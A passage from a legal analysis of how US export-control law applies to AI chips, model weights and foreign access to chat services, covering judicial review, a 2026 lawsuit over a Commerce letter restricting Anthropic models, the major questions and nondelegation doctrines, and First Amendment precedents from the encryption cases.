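| A share of chip revenue is a prohibited license fee | The Act, section 4815(c) | Good, if a company is willing to sue |
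| Commerce imposed an interim control without identifying the technology | The Act, section 4817 | Fair |
| Model weights are not an item | The Act's definitions and the EAR | Poor |
| Answering a prompt is not an export | Mainly the EAR and BIS's opinions | Poor |
| A military-intelligence rule can't cover every foreigner | The EAR, section 744.22 | Very poor |
| The model was not dangerous | The facts | None |

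Limits on judicial review most weaken the objection about remote use. That objection is strong on the merits, but it relies on BIS's regulations and advisory opinions because Congress left the definition of "export" open-ended. If courts won't enforce BIS's regulations through ultra vires review, a challenger has to show that the Act itself plainly excludes remote use, which is much harder. The D.C. Circuit only doubted that courts can enforce the regulations this way and decided the case on other grounds, so a future challenger could still argue that they can.

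The pending Remote Access Security Act probably wouldn't help a challenger argue that Commerce lacks power over cloud access. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument from Changji, which had cited a bill that would have made human rights abuse a mandatory ground for listing. Changji argued that Congress wouldn't need the bill if Commerce already had the power to list companies on that ground. The court replied that the bill could be meant to settle the dispute, and that courts shouldn't use later legislative history to interpret a statute.

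The fee objection has the clearest text behind it, but Nvidia and AMD have little reason to antagonize the agency that licenses their sales.

One rule does favor challengers. The D.C. Circuit noted in the FedEx case that, under one of its earlier decisions, a court hearing an ultra vires claim may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. Commerce therefore might not be able to defend the June letter under its general power to notify individual exporters, which the letter did not cite. The government could reply that the military-intelligence rule, which the letter did cite, rests on that general power.

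### Whether *Loper Bright* helps

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now work out the best reading themselves. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) writes that the change could threaten BIS's national security decisions but expects courts to uphold them.

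*Loper Bright* probably poses little threat to export controls. The Court based that decision on section 706 of the APA, under which the reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law", and section 4821(a) exempts export controls from section 706. A challenger could answer that the Court also relied on an older principle, that interpreting the law is a judge's job under the Constitution. But on ultra vires review the judge asks whether the agency's reading is plainly wrong, not whether it is the best one, and the Supreme Court restated that strict test in the nuclear waste case a year after *Loper Bright*.

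The end of *Chevron* deference has widened the gap between exporters and most others who sue agencies. Judges now interpret the statute for themselves in most such suits, but exporters still face ultra vires review, which the D.C. Circuit described in 2022 as more deferential to agencies than *Chevron*.

*Loper Bright* weakens part of the reasoning in Changji's case. The D.C. Circuit gave little weight to the argument that naming some grounds for listing excludes others, partly because it presumed that Congress leaves unanswered questions to agencies, a general presumption that *Loper Bright* rejected. The court would probably have reached the same result without it, since it also relied on the Secretary's residual power and on deference in foreign affairs.

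### Enforcing the duty to take comments

Congress did not expressly give anyone the right to enforce the emerging-technology provision's own requirement for notice and comment, so a challenger would again have to rely on ultra vires review.

The D.C. Circuit's version of the test covers an agency that "disregards a specific and unambiguous statutory directive", which would seem to include one that never asked for comments. The Supreme Court's 2025 wording makes the claim harder because it requires a prohibition, and a duty to take comments is not quite that. A challenger's best response is *Leedom v. Kyne*, where the labor board also skipped a required step. Congress had forbidden the board to create a mixed unit without a vote, and the emerging-technology provision similarly lets Commerce control only technology "identified" through the required process.

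A complaint about timing alone would probably fail, since the provision does not clearly require comments before an interim control begins. A challenger would have a stronger case against something like the June letter, which involved neither an interagency process nor a request for comments. Even if the challenger won, Commerce might reissue the same control under its general powers, which require no comments.

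### Constitutional claims

The exemption does not bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak very clearly if it wants to bar such claims, and section 4821(a) concerns only the APA. In FedEx's case, the trial court rejected on the merits the claim that strict liability violated due process, and FedEx did not appeal that ruling.

A company that challenged a control on model weights as a restriction on speech could therefore get a full hearing without having to show that Commerce's reading of the Act was plainly wrong. This gives challengers a reason to put constitutional claims first even when their statutory arguments are stronger.

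### Penalties and prosecutions

A company that BIS accuses of a violation gets more procedural protection than one that objects to a rule. Under the U.S. Code, BIS can impose a civil penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing. The maximum fine for each violation is the greater of $300,000, before inflation adjustments, and twice the value of the transaction. If BIS treated service to each of 10,000 foreign customers as a separate violation, the maximum total fine would be at least $3 billion. BIS can also bar the company from exporting.

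It is uncertain whether the company can then go to court. The 1979 Act, as later amended, let a company appeal to the D.C. Circuit on whether it was liable. The 2018 Act has no equivalent, and its penalty section restores the APA's rules on hearings without mentioning those on judicial review. Read literally, the section gives the company a hearing but no APA right to challenge the outcome in court.

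A company could argue that the exception for penalties in section 4821(a) lifts the whole exemption. That stretches the text, but courts presume that Congress wants some judicial review, and it would be strange to require a formal hearing and then leave its result almost beyond challenge. Settlements usually keep the question from coming up. FedEx, for example, waived judicial review in both of its settlements with BIS.

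A criminal trial would give the fullest hearing on what the law means. In a prosecution over API access, the judge would have to decide whether answering a prompt is an export, not just whether BIS's view was plainly wrong.

The defendant still couldn't contest Commerce's reasons for controlling an item. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), defendants charged with exporting high-technology equipment without licenses asked for documents on why Commerce had put the equipment on the control list, hoping to show that it didn't belong there. The Ninth Circuit refused, because it considered the listing a foreign policy and national security judgment that courts could not review. It left room for a claim that the Secretary had exceeded the authority Congress delegated. If BIS listed a model, a defendant could therefore argue that a model is not an "item", but not that this one was too weak to be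 worth controlling.

Hardly any company would break the rules just to get this hearing, because a conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Appeals within Commerce

Under BIS's regulations, a person directly and adversely affected by one of its administrative actions can also appeal to the Under Secretary, generally within 45 days. A person cannot use this process to appeal a regulation. The action stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it.

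This route is better suited to a license denial than to a major policy decision. If Anthropic had appealed the June letter, it would have been asking Under Secretary Kessler to overrule his boss, Lutnick, who had signed it. Companies on the Entity List instead petition the interagency committee that listed them. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

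### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, filed the first lawsuit over the June letter. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. On 23 June 2026, it asked a federal court in Washington to set the letter aside. Anthropic did not join the suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada. The letter would therefore have hurt Legion even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

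Legion alleged that the letter went beyond ECRA, IEEPA (the emergency-powers statute) and the APA, according to MLex. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

Section 4821(a), which exempts functions exercised "under" the Act from APA review, would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could have argued that an order outside the Act is not a function exercised under it. FedEx made this argument in a footnote, and the D.C. Circuit called it a repackaged ultra vires claim that FedEx had in any case raised too briefly. The argument would also make the exemption pointless, because it would protect only lawful decisions, which don't need it.

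Legion's strongest claim may have been the one about informational materials, because ultra vires review requires a specific prohibition and ECRA specifically bars controls on what IEEPA's exemptions protect. But a model, or access to one, may not be informational material. Legion's major questions claim relied on a doctrine that resolves doubt about the statute against the agency, but ultra vires review resolves that doubt in the agency's favor.

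Legion also needed standing, meaning an injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. Its injury came through Anthropic, which received Commerce's letter and decided how to comply. But the Supreme Court accepts injuries that result from a third party's predictable response. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of emissions rules for carmakers because the rules were likely to reduce fuel sales. Legion's case for standing looks at least as good, since it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and lost access because of the letter. Anthropic restored the model the day after Commerce withdrew the requirement, which suggests that a court order would also have restored access.

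If Legion had won, the ruling might have helped only Legion. Without the APA, Legion would have needed an injunction, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need. A judge could have allowed Anthropic to serve Legion and its Canadian developers while keeping the license requirement for everyone else.

Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, so the court did not rule on any of these questions. If Legion had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot.

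The D.C. Circuit's short unpublished decision in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007) would have given the government some support. The State Department had been denying the company's applications to export defense goods, but while the appeal was pending, the department told the company that it would end this policy. The court dismissed the case because the company had given no reason to expect the denials to resume, and it left open whether the APA applies to such denials.

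Legion had a much better reason to expect another letter, since Commerce had expressly reserved the right to bring the requirement back. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had removed him from it and said it would not relist him on the information it then had. Legion's case was probably not moot either, because even if a new letter to Anthropic would depend on new facts, as the government could have argued, it would raise the same question of whether using a model is an export. If Legion dismissed the case in the ordinary way, it can sue again should Commerce send another letter.

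### Whether courts should have a larger role

The first argument for limited review is that export controls may need to take effect quickly. If BIS announced in March that it would restrict a chip in June, foreign buyers would stock up in April and May. An is-informed letter avoids this because, as Rozenshtein explains, it takes effect immediately. Officials may also be relying on intelligence they can't disclose, or using a control as leverage in talks with another government, so a judge who suspended the control might do damage without knowing it.

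These are good reasons to let BIS act without first taking public comments, and to make judges cautious about second-guessing how dangerous a product is. But they do little to justify keeping judges from deciding what "export" means, because that question doesn't depend on secret evidence and a court can answer it after the control has taken effect.

Other checks are weaker for letters than for rules. Under section 4821(c), the President must notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and give them the reasons for the amendment. The section does not mention letters to individual companies, although the June letter had a larger immediate effect than many published rules.

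Courts have also reviewed similar security claims under other laws. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled that security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The two results suggest that the government can still win when judges review its security claims.

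Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of advanced models. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to assess a reported danger before imposing a temporary order, and 30 days to issue a written decision. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and courts could review the result. Moloney makes a more modest proposal, that officials give companies on the Entity List the facts behind a decision and cite the provisions of the Act that support it. BIS could do the same in its letters without waiting for Congress.

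Congress could also amend section 4821(a) more narrowly, restoring ordinary judicial review for questions about what the Act means and leaving the rest of the exemption in place. BIS could still restrict a chip or a model immediately, but an affected company could then ask a judge whether the Act allowed the restriction.

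## Major questions, delegation and free speech

Three larger objections would remain even if BIS amended its rules and followed every procedure in the Act. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide something as important as who may use frontier AI models. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to the executive. And the First Amendment restricts laws that make people get a license before they speak. Courts can hear the delegation and speech claims despite the Act's exemption from ordinary review, because those claims are constitutional. The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, so it would be most useful as a defense in a criminal trial, where the judge has to decide what the Act means.

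How strong each objection is depends on whether BIS is controlling a shipment of chips to Malaysia, a private copy of weights sent to Ireland, or a public chat service with foreign customers:

| Objection | Chips | Closed weights | Public chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major questions | Weak | Fairly weak | Serious, if courts apply the doctrine at all |
| Nondelegation | Very weak | Very weak | Weak |
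| Free speech | Very weak | Uncertain | Strong |

### The major questions argument

Applying the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency force a nationwide move away from coal. Against a license requirement for using AI models, the argument has four premises:

1. Power over who may use frontier models has vast economic and political importance.
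2. The government had not used export law this way before 2026.
3. The Act's power to control exports of items does not clearly cover it.
4. The doctrine applies even to a statute about national security and foreign affairs.

The importance of the power is the easiest of these to show. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts considered the significance of the authority the President had claimed. By that measure, it matters little that the June letter to Anthropic named two models and lasted 18 days, because the theory behind it would let Commerce require a license for every foreigner's use of every American model. Roberts compared the tariffs with earlier major questions cases, where the stakes ranged from billions of dollars in compliance costs to $430 billion in student debt. Such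 a license requirement would plausibly fall within that range. But chip controls are expensive too. BIS's 2025 letter about the H20 cost Nvidia $4.5 billion, so the stakes alone don't distinguish controls on a chat service from controls on chips.

The three controls differ more in how new they are. The government has required licenses for computing equipment for decades. It has also required them for encryption software since before the Act, and a control on weights extends that practice to a new kind of file. A control on answering prompts reverses BIS's earlier position, which it had given to companies, that remote use of a program was not an export.

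Roberts found it significant that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. The same argument is weaker for the Act because it dates only from 2018 and public chat services are even newer. BIS's earlier opinions are better evidence than the absence of controls.

The government can reply that Congress wanted the Act to cover things nobody had thought of yet. Cremean writes that policymakers deliberately drafted it broadly, with emerging technologies in mind, so that agencies could interpret it expansively. That is a good argument for controlling model weights, but it is less convincing for chat services, because Congress can expect new technologies without expecting new kinds of export. Roberts also rejected the idea that a statute about major problems must delegate every major power its words could support.

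### Whether the words are clear enough

The Act's wording clearly covers chips, and it fairly clearly covers weights because Congress defined "item" to include software and technology. Its coverage of a chat service is harder to establish because providing one may not be an "export".

In the tariff case, six justices reasoned that when Congress lets the President impose tariffs, it usually uses words such as "duty" and sets limits, and that it had done neither in IEEPA. A similar comparison counts against using ECRA to control chat services. In the Arms Export Control Act, Congress let the President designate "defense services" as well as "defense articles". In ECRA, it mentioned services mainly in connection with weapons and nuclear projects, and it gave the President no general power over them.

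The tariff ruling also offers the government some support. The Court distinguished its 1976 decision in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG*, which had let the President charge license fees on imported oil, partly because the statute there let him take such action "as he deems necessary". The Court called this "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" that IEEPA lacks. The Secretary's residual power under ECRA to take any other action necessary to carry out the subchapter looks similar. But the statute in *Algonquin* also mentioned duties expressly, whereas nothing near the residual power mentions remote use.

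### Foreign affairs after the tariff ruling

A challenger would have the most trouble showing that the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it in the tariff case. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented and argued for a foreign affairs exception.

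Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes because emergencies can give a President a pretext for taking over Congress's powers. This has little direct bearing on ECRA, which requires no declaration of emergency. A challenger could argue that the danger is therefore greater, because the President can use the Act at any time and Congress would normally need a veto-proof majority to stop a control. The government could argue that a permanent statute with listed purposes is less open to such abuse.

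Roberts was more cautious about foreign affairs. He accepted that Congress may want to give the President wide discretion in many security matters, but saw no reason to presume this "when it comes to tariffs", because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He expressly left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

The government has the stronger argument. A challenger can answer that the Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Roberts's reasoning depended heavily on Congress's control of taxation, and an ordinary export control raises no money.

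The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counts four opinions in the case that embrace the doctrine in different ways, while The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. Both descriptions seem fair. A company challenging an export control could not count on five votes to apply the doctrine. It would do better to argue that "export" in its ordinary sense does not include answering a prompt, and to use the stakes and the novelty as supporting evidence. The three justices who thought the doctrine unnecessary could accept that argument, as could Barrett, who, according to Gorsuch's concurrence, regards the doctrine as only routine interpretation.

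The objection becomes stronger when officials use their control over foreign access to shape what Americans can use. Commerce withdrew the June requirement after Anthropic made commitments about its current and future releases, which also go to American customers. If this became the normal way to approve new models, Commerce would in effect be running a domestic licensing system under an export statute. A court would have good reason to require clearer authorization from Congress before allowing that, even if it usually defers on foreign affairs.

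### Demands for chip revenue

Chip controls are vulnerable to a different part of the tariff ruling, which six justices joined and which does not depend on the major questions doctrine. In that part, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

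The Court's reading of "regulate" in IEEPA bears directly on Nvidia's agreement to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. ECRA lets officials control exports and attach conditions to licenses, but its general powers do not expressly include raising revenue. If "regulate" does not include taxation, it is hard to see why "control" should. The Court added that reading a taxing power into IEEPA would make that statute partly unconstitutional, because IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. That point is even stronger for ECRA, which covers only exports and related activities.

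The duty connected with the H200 is safer on this ground, since Congress did mention duties in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act.

### Whether Congress delegated too much

Congress may give an agency wide discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A challenger to ECRA would argue that the statute's ten policy paragraphs have competing aims and so supply no such principle, and that nobody could enforce any principle they do contain because Congress barred ordinary judicial review. The challenger would add that the Secretary of Commerce in effect writes criminal law, since violations can bring long prison terms.

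The leading case on this argument involved Ognian Bozarov, a Bulgarian trade official. In 1981 he began negotiating to buy machines for making computer discs from a Dutch company, which found an American supplier. The machines were on the control list, but Bozarov maintained that his partners had told him the machines needed no license. Prosecutors indicted him in 1983 but apparently never notified him, and officers arrested him in 1990 when he arrived in San Francisco. The trial judge dismissed the indictment, ruling that Congress could not both delegate control over exports and bar judicial review.

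The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Dorothy Nelson (1992), in *United States of America v. Ognian Bozarov*, answered each part of the argument:

- **Review.** An intelligible principle serves to guide officials and to let Congress see whether they have obeyed it. The availability of judicial review counts in a statute's favor, but the Constitution does not always require it.
- **Criminal law.** Congress itself made it a crime to export without a required license. The Secretary only decides which goods need one.
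- **Foreign policy.** Congress cannot revise a control list fast enough to keep up with events, and the country needs one policy, not a different one in each judicial circuit.

Nelson also found that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the Secretary had exceeded the powers Congress delegated. For instance, an exporter could sue if the Secretary began controlling exports for reasons outside the statute.

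The reasoning applies fairly well to ECRA, but not automatically. Nelson limited the holding to the 1979 Act, which had more detailed criteria and let applicants go to court if Commerce missed its licensing deadlines. ECRA gives applicants no equivalent right. Claims that an agency has exceeded its powers have also become harder to win, especially since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in the nuclear waste case. Nelson described the surviving forms of review as having "bolstered" the conclusion, but elsewhere gave them as the reason for it. A challenger could therefore argue that the 1992 decision depended on a kind of review that is now much weaker.

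Even so, the challenger would probably lose. Broad delegations over exports are nearly as old as the Constitution. In 1794, Congress let President Washington impose an embargo on shipping while Congress was in recess. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit upheld the Arms Export Control Act against a similar challenge. According to a case summary by Willamette University (2012), the court reasoned that delegations over foreign affairs deserve even more deference than others.

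*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) does not change the answer. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Challengers argued that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission an unlimited power to tax. The Supreme Court upheld the system six to three because Congress had set out the policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The case did not involve a bar on judicial review, so it does not settle that part of the argument. But the Court kept the lenient test Nelson relied on, and Kavanaugh wrote separately that Congress often intends to give the President broad flexibility in national security and foreign policy.

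Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have applied a stricter test, but they might not agree about exports. In his concurrence in the tariff case, Gorsuch wrote that Thomas believes Congress may delegate most of its powers to the President without limit, including its power over tariffs.

The objection has little force against a control on chips or weights, because deciding which goods and files need a license is the kind of task that Nelson approved. It has a little more force against a control on chat services. If "export" can mean any interaction between an American computer and a foreigner, it is harder to show that Congress limited the government's powers. A court troubled by this would probably read the Act narrowly rather than strike it down, since judges usually avoid constitutional questions when a reasonable interpretation lets them.

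### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government treated encryption software much as it later treated model weights, as a file whose export could harm national security. Three people who wanted to share such software sued on free speech grounds, but the results were less decisive than people often assume.

When Philip Karn asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, it said that the book, which had source code printed in it, needed no license but that a diskette containing the same code did. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the diskette's classification as a defense article. The court could hear the free speech claim but rejected it because the rule was neutral about content and met the test from *United States v. O'Brien*. In that 1968 case about burning a draft card,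 the Supreme Court allowed limits on expressive conduct that serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more expression than necessary.

Karn appealed, but President Clinton then moved control over nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce. In *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules, so it never decided whether Richey was right.

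Daniel Bernstein had more success, for a time. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish the code, instructions in English and an academic paper about it. Officials later dropped the requirement for the paper. Judges Fletcher, Bright and Nelson ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Fletcher's majority opinion held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before speaking. The opinion found it unconstitutional because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and because applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no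 access to a court.

The government argued that its concern was the code's function rather than the ideas it expressed. Fletcher replied that expression does not lose constitutional protection because it has a practical function. Judge Thomas Nelson (not the judge who wrote *Bozarov*) dissented, comparing encryption code to a tool for building a machine. He thought Bernstein might still show that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to academic work, but saw no reason to strike them down for everyone.

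The majority opinion is no longer law because *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew it in September 1999 and ordered a rehearing by a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a ruling on whether they were constitutional, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

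Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. Security interests can outweigh the interest in speech, but the government must show that the harms are real and that the restriction will materially reduce them. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the January 2000 export rules were valid and sent the case back to the trial court to consider them.

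*Junger* is the only one of the three cases with an appellate ruling on speech that still stands. That ruling supports treating some code as speech, but no surviving appellate decision in these cases holds that requiring an export license for code is unconstitutional.

### Whether weights are expression

The argument that weights are speech extends the protection for source code to another kind of file, but Fletcher and Martin both relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to communicate. Nobody can read weights or communicate with them this way. They are closer to object code, and Fletcher and colleagues expressly declined to say whether object code is expressive.

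A company could answer that something can be expressive even if people can't read it directly. Nobody can hear music by looking at the groove in a record, but the record still carries a musician's performance to a listener. The comparison only partly works, because a record reproduces a performance that someone chose to make, while a model produces answers that nobody at the company has seen. Developers do choose a model's training data and try to shape its character, so weights contain some human choices, but an engine's design does too, so containing human choices isn't enough to make weights expressive.

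The reason for sharing the weights may matter more than the format. A university group that releases a model so others can check its results is taking part in scientific exchange, and a license requirement for that release would be close to the one in Bernstein's case. The California company communicates very little when it sends its closed weights to a server in Ireland, because it does so to serve customers faster and takes care that nobody else sees them.

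Current export law excludes published weights, so it mostly avoids the university group's stronger claim. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this exclusion as reflecting First Amendment values.

Even if a court found that closed weights are expressive, the government could win under Martin's approach by showing that a foreign intelligence service could misuse them and that a license requirement would reduce that risk. The government would need evidence about the particular model. A threshold based only on training compute, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would be harder to defend if it also covered harmless models.

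### Chips and chat services

A chip control is easy to defend against a speech claim. In the *Bernstein* opinion, Fletcher contrasted the encryption rules with a building permit law, which raises no prior restraint problem merely because a newspaper may need a permit for a printing plant. Chips resemble the printing plant. People can use them to produce speech, but also to design drugs or recommend products, and BIS does not base its chip licensing decisions on the content of the speech the chips will be used to produce.

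Restrictions on a public chat service are far more open to a First Amendment challenge, because the service's whole purpose is to exchange words. The government can argue that a model's answers are nobody's speech, since no person wrote them or knew what they would be. Courts have not settled that question, but customers' own rights do not depend on it. People use chat services to research, argue and write, and the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to speak. The June letter also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, who have these rights too.

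A company may also object on its own behalf. Fletcher rejected the idea that a rule burdens speech less because it applies only to exports. She reasoned that the right in question was Bernstein's right to speak, and that cutting him off from a foreign audience interfered with it. That reasoning would help Anthropic if a court accepted that the company speaks through its model.

If an export control on a chat service restricts only answers about attacking computer systems, it singles out speech by its subject, and courts usually apply their strictest test to such rules. A control on all foreign use is more neutral, but it would also block a student in Toronto from asking about Shakespeare. The narrow version still seems easier to defend, because detailed instructions for breaking into a particular system are closer to a tool than to an opinion, and the government can connect them to a specific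 harm.

The June letter had most of the defects that Fletcher found in the encryption rules. It was also harsher in one respect, because the military-intelligence rule it cited carried a presumption of denial, while officials had reviewed applications for encryption software case by case.

### Safeguards for a licensing system

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because courts could later decide that weights are speech and strike down a system without protections just when officials need it. If they decide otherwise, the government will have given up some speed and discretion.

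The usual starting point is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court set three requirements for film censorship: the censor must act within a short, fixed period, a court must promptly review the decision, and the censor must go to court and prove that it may suppress the film. Fletcher applied the first two requirements to the encryption rules and left open whether the third applies to every license.

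ECRA's current licensing system would fail the two requirements that Fletcher applied, because the President has no deadline for deciding a disputed application and Congress has exempted licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review.

BIS could fix part of this by regulation. It could publish the capabilities that make a model's weights subject to a license, set a firm date for each decision and give written reasons. It could also propose that the President accept a deadline. Congress would have to amend section 4821(a) to allow prompt court review, at least for licenses that restrict speech.

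The main objection to *Freedman* safeguards is that a film can do less damage than a set of weights. If BIS missed a deadline and the company then published the weights, nobody could recall the copies. A better rule would let BIS ask a judge for a short extension, but require the government to show why publication would be dangerous. Courts already allow prior restraints in extreme cases. The *Bernstein* opinion mentions a standard from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires the government to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government did not claim that Snuffle met that standard. It might be able to meet it for the weights of a model that could disable a power grid. It would have a harder time with a chat service, because the company can suspend an account, change a filter or switch the model off.
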